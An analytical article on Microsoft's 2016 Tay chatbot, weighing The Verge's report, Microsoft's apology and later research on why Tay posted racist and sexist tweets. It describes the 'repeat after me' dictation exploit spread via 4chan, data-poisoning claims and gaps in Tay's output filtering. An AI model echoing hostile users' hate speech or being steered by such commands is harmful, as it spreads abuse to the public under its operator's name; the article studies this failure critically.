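# The Verge's 2016 report on Microsoft's Tay chatbot

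## What The Verge reported about Tay

Tay was a chatbot, a program that replies to people's messages in ordinary language. Microsoft released it on 23 March 2016, and within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages on Twitter. The Verge published James Vincent's article about this, *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), on 24 March, one of many news stories about Tay that day. The episode became a standard example of a company releasing a learning system without adequate safeguards, such as filters, testing before release and human monitoring.

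Microsoft's Technology and Research group and its Bing search team built Tay to study what they called "conversational understanding". They aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24, described on Tay's website as "the dominant users of mobile social chat services" in the country (quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay*, 2016). Tay wrote as a flippant 19-year-old, using slang and emoji, and Microsoft billed it as "AI fam from the internet that's got zero chill". On launch day, Vanian's *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported that people could talk to Tay on Twitter and the messaging apps GroupMe and Kik. CNNMoney (2016) also found accounts on Snapchat and Facebook. A Microsoft spokeswoman told CNNMoney that Tay was only for entertainment, though the company would use whatever Tay learned to "inform future products".

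Microsoft said little about how Tay worked. It said it had built Tay from public data, using AI together with material written by a staff that included improvisational comedians, but Vanian noted that it didn't name the AI techniques. According to *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), a study of how Twitter users reacted to Tay, the chatbot grew out of XiaoIce, another Microsoft chatbot with about 20 million registered users, mainly on Chinese social media. Neff and Nagy write that both programs could store records of how conversations go, search through them, and use them to rank possible answers to a new message. Tay also had set routines for telling jokes, sharing horoscopes, commenting on selfies and playing Two Truths and a Lie.

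A widely quoted sentence on Tay's website began, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets," and went on to offer that user a more personalised experience. The rest of the website's description, which a user copied into a comment on Product Hunt, a site for discussing new products, also suggests personalisation. It said that Tay might build a "simple profile" of each person, and that Microsoft might keep anonymised conversations for up to a year to improve the service. Kati London, a Microsoft researcher, made a similar promise in an interview with BuzzFeed. *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* (Walker, 2016) quotes her more fully, as saying that Tay gets smarter about how to speak "to you" in a more relevant way.

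Microsoft's public description of Tay clearly covered remembering a user's taste in music and using it when they came back. It is harder to tell from the wording whether "smarter" also meant taking users' opinions and repeating them to strangers, which is quite different.

### Rules, echoes and learning

Much of the argument about Tay concerns what caused particular replies, so it helps to distinguish the possible causes before looking at Vincent's findings.

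A rule-based reply is an answer that developers write in advance, or specify how to build, and that certain words trigger. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, worked entirely this way. Neff and Nagy explain that it picked out the most important keywords in a message, worked out their context, and applied a rule to rephrase the message. Tay also had at least some prepared answers. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) mentions ones for sensitive topics such as Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold.

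Echoing means repeating the words of the current message, which leaves the chatbot unchanged for the next person. Learning from users means that what earlier people told the chatbot changes how it answers later people.

If a hundred people tell a chatbot that the moon is made of cheese and it repeats the line to each of them, it is echoing them. If someone new then asks what the moon is made of, and the chatbot answers "cheese" because of those messages, it has learned from users.

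The categories can overlap, since a developer can write a rule that makes a chatbot echo. A chatbot can also pick up offensive material from its training data (the text or other examples it learns from), including text its developers collected before the public used the chatbot. So an offensive reply from Tay that nobody asked for would be evidence against echoing, but it wouldn't by itself show that users taught Tay anything.

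### Vincent's claims and the evidence for them

Vincent began with a shortened version of Microsoft's promise. In his version, Tay gets smarter the more you chat with it, learning to engage people through "casual and playful conversation". Microsoft had used that phrase in a separate sentence about entertaining people, and had linked getting smarter to personalisation. The difference is small, but Vincent's version gives a broader idea of what Tay was supposed to learn.

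The Verge's full headline also says it all took "less than a day", and this part is well supported. Tay's first tweet went out on 23 March. Vincent embedded its last tweet, a sign-off about needing sleep, and gave its time as just past midnight. The Guardian (2016) counted 16 hours of conversation.

Vincent then wrote that people sent Tay "misogynistic, racist, and Donald Trumpist remarks" and that Tay, "being essentially a robot parrot with an internet connection", began repeating them back. His evidence at this point is a tweet from a user called Gerry, with screenshots of Tay's posts, joking that the bot had gone from finding humans "super cool" to "full nazi" in under 24 hours. Screenshots like these establish that Tay posted the words, but they are much weaker evidence of why, because a tweet that looks like a statement of belief may be a reply repeating what a user typed first.

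Vincent acknowledged this problem in the next paragraph, writing that the screenshots seemed to show that Tay had absorbed the worst of the internet, but "it's not quite as straightforward as that". He based this on a search through Tay's timeline, which by then held more than 96,000 tweets. (MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) gives the same figure; Neff and Nagy give more than 93,000.) Over 16 hours, that is about a hundred tweets a minute. Vincent can hardly have read them all by the next morning, so he presumably searched for particular words and phrases.

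The search turned up the "repeat after me" command. If a user sent Tay that phrase followed by some text, Tay would post the text, "allowing anybody to put words in the chatbot's mouth". Vincent concluded that "many of the bot's nastiest utterances" were copies of what users had written, and included a picture of one such tweet, since deleted. This is the best-supported finding in the piece, because anyone who can see both halves of an exchange can check it. It is also imprecise, because Vincent didn't say how many tweets were offensive, how many were copied, or how the search worked. "Many" could mean a third of them or nearly all. The Guardian went further and wrote that Tay "in most cases" was only repeating other people's inflammatory statements, but it gave no count either.

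Some replies didn't fit this explanation. Vincent's main example, which he credited to The Guardian, came from an unremarkable conversation in which a user asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied: "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Vincent called such remarks "unprompted", though here the user had asked a question but hadn't supplied the answer. Similarly, on launch day, a reporter at MIT Technology Review mildly taunted Tay for failing to choose between two pop singers, and Tay responded with a crude remark about sexual violence.

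Vincent inferred from the Gervais reply that "some of the bad stuff Tay is being told is sinking in", rightly qualifying the claim with "it seems". The inference may be correct, but the reply dates from Tay's first day, and Vincent didn't trace it to anything a user had said earlier. It could equally have come from the public data that Microsoft used to build Tay, or from the program combining fragments about atheism, comedians and dictators that nobody had put together before.

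The Verge also observed that Tay had no "coherent ideology". Within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer", and had also posted "i love feminism now". It was also inconsistent about Caitlyn Jenner, the athlete and television personality, who is a trans woman. When users tweeted her former name, "Bruce Jenner", at Tay, some replies praised her as a hero and a beautiful woman, and another denied that she was a woman. Vincent added that nobody had asked Tay to repeat the remarks about Jenner. He did not say this about the feminism tweets, so some of those may have been repeated at users' request.

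The Jenner replies are therefore the better evidence. The same two words produced opposite opinions, and users had dictated neither. A program that picks its answers from a large stock of other people's sentences, as Neff and Nagy describe, could easily behave like this, because the stock contains both opinions. New America later cited Vincent on this point to argue that headlines calling Tay a neo-Nazi overstated how much of a world view it had.

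Vincent was less careful about Microsoft's precautions. He began cautiously, writing, "It's unclear how much Microsoft prepared its bot for this sort of thing". He then cited Microsoft's website, where the company described its public data as "modeled, cleaned, and filtered", and wrote that after launch "filtering went out the window". But the longer quotation in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot* makes clear that the developers had filtered the source data. Microsoft was describing how it had prepared the material that went into Tay, not promising to screen what came out, so the offensive tweets don't show that it had dropped a filter it once had.

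A few lines later, Vincent drops the caution altogether and writes that even big corporations like Microsoft "forget to take any preventative measures". "Any" was too strong, because Tay had the prepared answers about Eric Garner and, according to Microsoft sources cited in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, some filters for vulgarity.

Vincent ended by asking how anyone can teach AI from public data "without incorporating the worst traits of humanity", and whether it matters if users are awful when developers make bots that mirror them. His evidence bears only on the second question, because nearly everything in the story concerns how Tay behaved after its public release. The first concerns the data Microsoft gave Tay before then, which no one outside the company could inspect.

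### "Taught" in the headline, copying in the text

Twitter users got Tay to post racist remarks, in many of the worst cases by dictating them. Tay also produced some offensive remarks that nobody had dictated, and Vincent thought it likely that Tay had retained some of what people were telling it. The headline's claim that Twitter users taught Tay to be racist is stronger than the text supports.

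The headline says Tay learned from users, but the text mainly shows it echoing them. To support the headline, Vincent would have needed something like a neutral question that Tay answered harmlessly in the morning and offensively at night, or a remark no one had dictated that matched what other users had been telling it. The story has neither. That doesn't make "taught" false, and other writers argued for it on other grounds, but on Vincent's evidence it was a guess. His evidence doesn't support "racist asshole" either, since the words suggest a settled character and the text describes a program that both praised and insulted the same woman.

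The Guardian's coverage was similar. Its story opens with Twitter users "teaching its chatbot how to be racist" and only much further down adds that Tay was mostly repeating them. Vincent made this point earlier, in his third paragraph, and supported it with a search of the tweets.

### The two updates of 24 March

The Verge updated the story twice on the day it appeared, according to notes at the end. At 6:50 a.m. US Eastern Time, it added that Microsoft had been deleting offensive tweets. The deletions limit how far anyone can check Vincent's work, because they were already shrinking the timeline Vincent had searched. At 10:52, it added a statement that Microsoft had emailed to Business Insider, which called some of Tay's responses "inappropriate" and said the company was making adjustments. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI systems, holds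 the full text of both Vincent's story and Business Insider's. The Business Insider story likewise noted that users had dictated some of the offensive tweets but not all.

Vincent's story is a first-morning account, written before Microsoft had explained itself. It describes Tay as having "called it a night" and doesn't mention that Microsoft had taken the chatbot offline, which MIT Technology Review reported the same day. Microsoft apologised on 25 March, and The Verge covered the apology in a separate story by another reporter, *Microsoft apologizes for 'offensive and hurtful tweets' from its AI bot* (Statt, 2016).

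## Microsoft's shutdown, apology and explanation

Only Microsoft had Tay's code, its training data and the full record of its conversations, so outsiders could check very little of the company's account of what went wrong. Microsoft was also facing widespread criticism, so it had a stake in how the failure was explained.

### The shutdown and the first statements

On 24 March, after Tay's midnight sign-off, Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets, according to The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016). It also blocked users who had prompted them, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*. Some offensive tweets were still up at 10 a.m. Pacific time, according to BuzzFeed News' *Racist Twitter Bot Went Awry Due To “Coordinated Effort” By Users*.

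That day Microsoft emailed reporters two different explanations. In the first, which The Verge added to its story, Microsoft attributed the inappropriate replies to what Tay was learning from some people's conversations with it. In the second, Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had found "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" and had taken Tay offline as a result. The second explanation is more favorable to Microsoft because it blames users, while the first implies that the offensive replies were a by-product of Tay working as designed. When BuzzFeed News asked why the company hadn't filtered words like the n-word and "holocaust", a spokesperson had no immediate explanation.

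### Peter Lee's apology

Microsoft's fullest official account is *Learning from Tay's introduction*, a blog post of 25 March by Peter Lee, the company's head of research. Lee wrote that Microsoft was "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", and that they did not represent what the company stood for or how it had designed Tay. He apologised for the harm but admitted only that Microsoft had failed to foresee one kind of attack, for which he took "full responsibility". He did not concede that releasing Tay on Twitter was a mistake, and called Twitter the "logical place" to reach a massive group of users.

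Lee wrote that before the launch, the developers had put in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay under various conditions, "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". A team can do that well and still learn little about what happens when someone tries to make the chatbot look bad. Lee also said that Microsoft had prepared for "many types of abuses", so it presumably did some hostile testing too, but he didn't name any of the abuses.

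Lee then blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The Washington Post and Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, both noted that he didn't say what the oversight was, which is the biggest gap in the post. Lee doesn't mention the "repeat after me" command, which reporters had described the day before, or say whether Tay had retained anything users told it. His wording fits either explanation, because a "specific vulnerability" that engineers are working to fix sounds like a feature they could switch off, but his later remark that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people" suggests learning.

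Lee also doesn't say who coordinated the attack, how many of the tweets came from it, or when Microsoft's staff noticed. Some reporting supports the word "coordinated". BuzzFeed News reported that word had spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, and Neff and Nagy cite a reporter who found people there sharing screenshots and instructions for making Tay repeat things. But an attack can't explain everything Tay said, because the person who asked about Ricky Gervais's religion wasn't attacking it, and the MIT Technology Review reporter had only teased it.

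Lee ended the post by arguing that developers can't predict every misuse without making mistakes, so they need to "iterate with many people and often in public forums", with great caution. He presented Tay as a test of whether the success of XiaoIce, the Chinese chatbot, would carry over to "a radically different cultural environment". One difference, Vanian explained, was that XiaoIce learned its language from a heavily censored web, where local watchdogs would probably shut trolls down. If that's right, Microsoft could infer little about Twitter from XiaoIce's good record, and the difference was a reason to start small.

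### The accidental return, and Zo

Lee had promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent, but Tay came back by accident five days later, on the morning of 30 March. It began tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers, as Fortune (2016) reported. It sent a few thousand tweets, including one about smoking cannabis in front of the police, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft's Tay Chatbot Trades Hate Speech For Olympic-Level Spamming In Floptastic Return*. Microsoft then made the account private. The Independent's *TayTweets* quotes Microsoft's explanation that it had "inadvertently activated" Tay during testing.

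Tay had been tweeting at itself and instantly replying, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's Tay AI makes brief, baffling return to Twitter* (2016). Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* guesses that the message was an automatic reply to anyone who wrote to Tay too often, and that Tay had sent it to itself. If so, the spam came from a rule-based reply meant to limit spam. HotHardware also raised the possibility of hacking, but Microsoft's explanation seems likelier. Either way, hostile users and machine learning had little to do with this second failure. If Microsoft's account is true, a test could still reach the live account a week after the first failure.

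Microsoft never released Tay again. Its successor, Zo, appeared in December 2016, first on Kik. Zo wouldn't engage with any mention of the Middle East, the Quran or the Torah, even a neutral one, though it would talk about Christianity. This fix was crude and incomplete. In 2017, Zo told a reporter who was chatting about healthcare that the Quran was violent. Microsoft withdrew Zo in stages during 2019.

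### Which safeguards Tay had

How wrong The Verge was about preventive measures depends partly on how much one trusts Microsoft. The claims about filtering, user studies and stress tests come from Lee. The claim about vulgarity filters comes from unnamed sources cited by BuzzFeed News, which also reported that Tay had no safeguards against people determined to corrupt it. The prepared answers about Eric Garner are stronger evidence, because anyone who raised the subject with Tay could see them.

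Tay's replies about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, are harder to interpret. On 23 March, while users were trying to win Tay over to Gamergate, it told one of them "i think i do". It later gave several people almost the same answer, that "Gamer Gate sux" and that all genders are equal. The Washington Post inferred that Tay's team, which included editorial staff, had stepped in. If so, the answer was a fix added after launch, and somebody at Microsoft was watching for at least part of the day and could change Tay's answers while it was running. Developers may instead have written the answer beforehand, with only certain wordings triggering it.

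In the most informative exchange, which BuzzFeed News reproduced, a user tried to goad Tay into an anti-Semitic remark, and Tay replied that it wasn't one to comment on such issues. The user then tried "repeat after me", and it worked. Neff and Nagy write that Tay deflected difficult questions in general, so the first reply may not have come from a safeguard against anti-Semitism. Whatever made Tay decline evidently applied to the answers it composed and not to text users told it to repeat. Tay's picture game had a similar gap. Tay would circle a face in a photograph and add a caption, and it did this even when the face was Hitler's.

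Microsoft had also tested Tay in a closed beta, a limited trial before the public launch. According to BuzzFeed News, someone asked Tay during the beta whether it would kill baby Hitler, and Tay answered "of course".

Tay therefore had cleaned source data, some vulgarity filtering, prepared answers on at least one sensitive subject, and a limited trial. It evidently lacked an effective check on the final text of every tweet, however that text was produced. In MIT Technology Review, the AI commentator Azeem Azhar suggested that Tay should have refused to respond to words such as "Holocaust" and "genocide", or answered them with a stock phrase. A list like that would have stopped many of the worst tweets if it had also been applied to Tay's output, but not the remark that Caitlyn Jenner isn't a real woman, which contains no forbidden word. Microsoft also went straight from a closed trial to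 all of Twitter, and whoever was watching didn't stop Tay for many hours.

### Who was to blame

Microsoft's statements emphasized the role of hostile users, and many people immediately disagreed. Daring Fireball's *Microsoft Disables Teen-Mimicking Chat Bot After It Started Posting Racist Tweets* (2016) commented only, "Not sure how Microsoft didn't see this coming." The game developer Zoe Quinn, whom Tay had insulted at another user's prompting, wrote that designers who don't ask how their work could "be used to hurt someone" have failed. A commentary in the AI Incident Database complained that people tend to blame trolls for trolling instead of blaming designers for not making the system troll-proof.

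The computer scientist Joanna Bryson was more forgiving. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, Bryson (2016) wrote that Microsoft "certainly should have known better", because the state of the art was already higher, but that it had at least taken responsibility for its mistake. She contrasted Microsoft with Tony Veale, who had told a symposium that anyone who held him responsible for his own Twitter bots didn't understand agency.

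Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) make the longest argument that Microsoft should have foreseen the abuse, in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They define learning software as software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software stops changing at release, so when it goes wrong, someone on the team can usually trace the error to the code and fix it. Learning software keeps changing while the public uses it, and its developers may not understand it well enough to trace and fix its errors. They conclude that it "always has this sort of vulnerability". In their view, developers should expect it to misbehave even when they can't say how, and not knowing what a program will do is no excuse for releasing it.

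Miller and colleagues also used Lee's post to criticize Microsoft, arguing that the filtering and stress tests suggest the company knew harm was possible. Because Lee had written that public interaction was where the company "expected to learn more", they thought people should have been watching on the first day in particular. They called the takedown "reactive, not proactive", and wondered whether Microsoft had spotted the tweets itself or acted only after Twitter users objected. They wanted developers to begin in a controlled setting with volunteers, seek review from something like a university's ethics board, be open about what they don't know, and test for longer. They preferred the approach of Candid, a social media platform whose learning software scored users' posts but published none of its own.

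Some of this asks a lot. They write that human monitoring would have kept all the offensive tweets from the public, but this is true only if staff approve every tweet before it goes out. At about a hundred tweets a minute, Microsoft would have needed a large team or a much slower chatbot. (A slower chatbot might have been a good idea.)

Lee and his critics agree that nobody can fully predict how people will misuse such a system. Lee concludes that developers have to learn from mistakes, often in public, while Miller and colleagues think developers should test the system thoroughly under controlled conditions before releasing it to the public.

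Their argument relies heavily on Tay having learned its remarks from users. But where users simply dictated the words, the unpredictability of learning software had little to do with what Tay posted. If anything, that makes Microsoft's position worse, because no theory of learning software is needed to guess what strangers will do with a corporate account that posts whatever they type.

Neff and Nagy studied whom the public held responsible. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April, and found two main themes. Some people saw Tay as a victim, corrupted by Twitter, by millennials or by humanity in general, and one asked why Microsoft should apologise when it "just held up a mirror". Others saw a threat and compared Tay to the murderous machines of the *Terminator* films. Neff and Nagy don't say how common each view was, and their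 sample may not represent public opinion because they chose tweets that commented on Tay's behaviour or abilities. Neither view has much to do with Microsoft's design decisions, since people blamed either the public at large or runaway technology.

Neff and Nagy thought neither explanation was satisfactory, and treated Lee's post as an example of the common view that technology is fine if people use it properly. They proposed the term "symbiotic agency" for cases where a program and its users act through each other, so that neither alone accounts for the result. XiaoIce supports this idea, since similar code had behaved well among different users on a different platform. But their theory is about what caused the tweets, and doesn't settle who was responsible for them. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) argue in *Tay is you* that the bot can't be directly responsible, because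 responsibility requires agency and rationality.

The people who typed slurs at Tay and Microsoft, which published them under its own name, are both to blame, and neither's fault excuses the other's. The critics have the better case on whether Microsoft could have foreseen the abuse. The team had written careful answers about Eric Garner, so it knew that users would bring up inflammatory subjects, and Twitter's harassment problem was well known. Lee may well be right that nobody at Microsoft had thought of this particular trick, but a check on outgoing tweets could still have caught much of the offensive output.

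### What Microsoft says Tay changed

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, addressed the subject within days. At a company event that March, he said bots should be "trustworthy" and inclusive, and he said Tay had failed that standard, according to Business Insider's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's rogue racist chatbot failed by its own standards*.

In September 2016 Nadella told Quartz that one of his biggest lessons from Tay was the need for AI that can withstand a "corpus attack", in which people pollute the text a system learns from. This explanation, known as data poisoning, is more specific than Lee's, but Nadella gave no evidence that it had happened to Tay. He called Tay a research prototype and the reaction "a shock". He also said Microsoft was now asking whether to launch such systems somewhere more limited first "and watch". In saying this, he came closer than Lee to admitting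 a problem with the launch itself.

At the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, Nadella said the episode had "really influenced our design principles" and that the company had to foresee such attacks (Shepherd, *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*). Discussing Tay on another occasion, he said that "the corpus of human data is full of biases" and that developers need tools to remove them (ITPro, *Satya Nadella*). He never made clear whether Tay's problem was bias in the source data or an attack after launch, which require different remedies.

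ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* describes what Microsoft did after Tay. About three months later, Nadella published an article in Slate calling for safeguards in AI development. In 2017 Microsoft set up the Aether Committee, an internal ethics board that could advise but not make or enforce policy. In 2018 it added an Office of Responsible AI to enforce policy. Staff there review "sensitive" uses, such as ones that could injure someone or deny them a loan. At the time of ITPro's report, most of the policies were still being piloted, and the head of the office, Natasha Crampton, expected to extend them across the company in 2021.

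The committees are real, but the claim that Tay led to them rests mainly on ITPro's reading and on what executives said later. *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) reports that in February 2023 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for the company's work on responsible AI. Scott was speaking in the week Microsoft launched a Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology, when the company had good reason to present an old embarrassment as the start of its expertise. Bing's chatbot soon embarrassed Microsoft too, when a persona called Sydney emerged in long conversations. CTech's *Microsoft's Sarah Bird* introduces that episode with "Remember Tay?"

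## Whether users taught Tay or made it repeat them

Vincent's evidence didn't settle whether users had taught Tay. If they had, their messages would have changed its later replies to other people, which echoing alone wouldn't do. The fault could also have come from text built into Tay before launch. In that case, Tay could have gone wrong in its first hour, and some of its sentences might appear on web pages from before 23 March.

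Tay could have repeated a slur on command and also stored it to use with someone else, so both explanations can be true of the same words. If a command to repeat the words appears above a tweet, it explains that tweet but doesn't prove that Tay never reused them.

### Trolling before and after the command

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Davi Ottenheimer, who writes about computer security, had noticed people on Twitter telling Tay to "repeat after me". Thomas then found the same trick on /pol/, a 4chan message board whose users enjoy provoking anyone mainstream or polite.

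Thomas dates the first /pol/ thread about Tay to 11:00 on 23 March. Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, an encyclopedia entry about the episode, puts it at about 2 p.m. Eastern time, so Thomas was presumably using Pacific time. For nearly six hours people on the board sent Tay more or less random provocations, and Thomas saw no sign that they knew how it worked. They found many of the replies funny, but Thomas judged that they hadn't corrupted Tay. At about 16:50 a user found the command by accident. Five minutes later someone posted instructions on /pol/, with an example showing that they worked.

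That was 7:55 p.m. on the East Coast, a little over four hours before Tay signed off at midnight. The 4chan instructions can't explain anything offensive that Tay posted before 7:55, although someone elsewhere may have found the command sooner.

The long afternoon of failed trolling is evidence, though inconclusive, against the idea that Tay quickly learned whatever people told it. Thomas illustrates the failure with only one exchange, and he didn't check whether Tay's answers to people outside /pol/ changed over the afternoon. The people from /pol/ may also have been a small share of Tay's users, or Tay may have taken in new material only every few hours.

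As far as Thomas could tell, Tay repeated each dictated line only when told to, and trolls then spread it by retweeting it or posting screenshots. A line that Tay used only once could reach thousands of people this way. Thomas had first written that text dictated through the command went into Tay's language system, where it became "reusable and remixable", and that further abuse reinforced it. This was a reasonable guess about a program that supposedly learned all the time. But at 5:25 that afternoon he added a note to the post saying "I now think that the previous paragraph is wrong", because he had searched for cases of Tay reusing the inserted text and found none.

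He deserves credit for leaving the mistake visible, but he didn't say how many tweets he had searched. Microsoft had also been deleting the worst tweets since the previous day, so it could have removed some examples of reuse before he looked.

### Where the command came from

Thomas thought that a developer had programmed "repeat after me" as a rule, because it was "just too imperative" to come from software built for chatting. He guessed that engineers had used it to feed Tay text during early development and that nobody removed it before launch. If so, it would fit the vulnerability that Lee mentioned but didn't name in his apology.

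A reader then told Thomas that chatbots of the late 1990s had a similar feature. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas followed this lead to ALICE, an older rule-based chatbot. Its rules, which anyone can copy and edit, are written in AIML, a simple language for pairing phrases a user might type with replies. Thomas found rules for "repeat after me" and "repeat this" in a 2001 copy of ALICE's rules. He inferred that Microsoft had used ALICE or a similar library and failed to remove the rule.

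Tay's "repeat after me" command does look like a rule, but its link to ALICE is weak. In the 2001 copy, ALICE responds to the phrase by refusing to play word games. When Thomas typed it into a live version of ALICE, he got only three dots. ALICE did repeat text that followed "repeat this", but neither version had the rule that Tay apparently had. Microsoft could have used a modified copy, as Thomas suggested, but "repeat after me" is also an ordinary English phrase that a developer could easily have come up with unaided.

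Thomas acknowledged that he hadn't seen Tay's code or Microsoft's test results, and that he might be wrong. An anonymous commenter on Exploring Possibility Space, who claimed to have worked on an early version of Tay, told him that it was a search engine and had nothing to do with AI. The commenter compared Tay to Google after a "googlebomb", in which people create links to push a chosen page up the search results. A successful googlebomb changes the results for everyone who searches, which is much like learning from users, so the comment wouldn't rule out learning even if true.

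### Was it almost always dictation?

Ottenheimer made a much stronger claim in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), that dictation "almost always" caused Tay's objectionable tweets and that AI was not involved in the incident.

Ottenheimer described the trick as having two steps. A user typed "repeat after me" and Tay replied that it would try. The user then sent the text, and Tay posted it. Tay had to remember the command for one turn, but this did not affect its replies to other users. According to Ottenheimer, attackers took screenshots of only the last step so that the text looked like Tay's own. He urged people to ask for the whole thread behind any offensive tweet.

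His "almost always" is harder to accept. He says he analysed tens of thousands of tweets, but he published only a "small non-random sample" and gave no count of offensive tweets or explanation of how he classified them. Reading 20,000 threads at ten seconds each would take about 55 hours, so he probably used some kind of search. If he searched for the command, he would mostly have found dictated tweets.

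Ottenheimer's sources also support a weaker claim than the one he makes. He writes that The Verge reached the same conclusion, but Vincent had written "many", not "all", and then described replies that nobody had dictated. Ottenheimer also cites Thomas's posts as proof, but Thomas had started from Ottenheimer's own discovery and claimed only that the command explained the worst cases.

Thomas was also suspicious of the opposite claim. Business Insider's *Microsoft deletes racist, genocidal tweets from AI chatbot Tay* (2016) said that users had dictated some of the tweets but "not all". Thomas objected that no one could vouch for this, because the article's pictures seemed to come from trolls' posts, not from Twitter threads. Fifteen minutes later he posted an exception, the Ricky Gervais reply. He had found its thread in Google's cache of saved web pages, and the thread didn't contain the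 command.

The crude reply that a reporter at MIT Technology Review received is another exception, and a troll can't have cropped it. "Almost always" allows for a few exceptions, but the command can't explain everything, because Tay must have selected or composed those replies some other way.

### The case for learning

Some experts thought Tay reused its conversations because of how Microsoft had designed it. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot* that Tay used people's text in both its personal replies and its tweets. He called this "recording, slicing, and reassembling strings of words" and doubted that it should be called "learning". By the test used here, it would still count as learning if one person's words turned up in replies to another.

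Dennis Mortensen, the head of an AI scheduling company, said much the same in Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016). He thought Tay continually took in new data, including users' exact conversations with it, because it would need fresh material to discuss the weather or the news. But a chatbot can get the news from news sites instead of from its users. Neither Mortensen nor Hammond pointed to a remark that Tay had learned from one user and repeated to another.

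Microsoft's first statement carries more weight because the company had the code. In it, Microsoft said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", but also called those responses "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". The second description would be equally true of a chatbot that posts whatever people dictate. Microsoft also wrote this short press statement while it was still deleting tweets.

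Know Your Meme claims that Tay began raising /pol/'s favourite themes with people who hadn't mentioned them, which is what the test for learning requires. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that users taught Tay. But the entry supports the claim with an image from 4chan, where people wanted Tay to appear to have adopted their views. It also doesn't show an earlier message that Tay could have learned the themes from, so they may have come from the older text.

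Smerity took the opposite view in *TayAndYou*, arguing that bad training data had made Tay toxic before launch and that it may have learned nothing afterwards. The evidence is a witty reply that copied a message from a month earlier nearly word for word. Users almost certainly didn't teach Tay that reply on 23 March, so Tay could reproduce older text. Smerity expected most of the notorious replies to be near-copies too, but gave only this example, which wasn't offensive.

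### Three examples

The dictated tweet that BuzzFeed News reproduced is the easiest to explain, because echoing fully accounts for it. The user used "repeat after me" only after goading had failed, so the messages Tay had received earlier that day hadn't been enough to make it produce such a remark undictated. BuzzFeed News nevertheless wrote that trolls used the command "to manipulate Tay into learning hate speech", and that Tay came to regurgitate the abuse on its own. To support that, it would have needed a later conversation in which Tay made the same remark to someone who hadn't dictated it.

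The user can't have dictated the Gervais reply, given the thread that Thomas found. He thought the reply looked like an ordinary mistake by a program drawing on a large body of text. Tay had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism, which people often mention together, and attached them to the wrong man. Thomas suggested that if the user had asked whether Gervais was a Christian, Tay might have answered that he learned religion from Jesus, "the inventor of Christianity". That sentence would have had the same structure, but hardly anyone would have noticed it.

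A bad recombination therefore seems the best explanation. Some of the material could have come from people on /pol/, who were sending Tay messages about Hitler that day, but arguments about Hitler and atheism were common online long before Tay, so it could have produced the reply without those messages. Like many later papers, IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) presents the reply as an example of Tay internalising what trolls had taught it, but it identifies no message that taught Tay this. Ottenheimer calls the exchange an "invested attack", which is no better supported.

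Tay's remarks on feminism probably have several causes. DW's *A racist machine* lists "feminism is cancer" among the lines that users got Tay to write, so Tay may have been repeating a user's words, although DW doesn't show how users did it. Another tweet in The Verge's list, "gender equality = feminism", resembles the answer about Gamergate and equal treatment that The Washington Post suspected Tay's staff of adding, so it may have been a rule-based reply. The other remarks may have come from a mix of old text, like the contradictory replies about Jenner.

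If users had taught Tay to hate feminism, its friendly remarks should mostly have come before its hostile ones. The Verge gives a span of 15 hours but no times for the individual tweets. The word "now" in "i love feminism now" probably means nothing, though it sounds like a change of mind. If it was one, and Tay posted that tweet last, then a day of abuse had the opposite of its intended effect.

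Tay may have learned from users, but these three examples, the best-known evidence that it did, can be explained without learning. One would also expect them from a chatbot that repeated what some people said and answered others badly.

### The surviving tweets and Microsoft's logs

Within a month, researchers were struggling to find Tay's tweets. In the thread *TayTweets Dataset* (Heinz, 2016), Lisa Heinz, a doctoral student at Ohio University, asked a mailing list of internet researchers whether anyone had saved them. Stuart Shulman, the head of a company with a tool for searching old tweets, searched 23 and 24 March and found none from Tay and about 122,000 from other people mentioning it. He supposed that Microsoft had deleted everything, but Heinz pointed out that the account was now private. Shulman's tool couldn't retrieve private or deleted tweets, so his search doesn't show how many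 Microsoft had removed.

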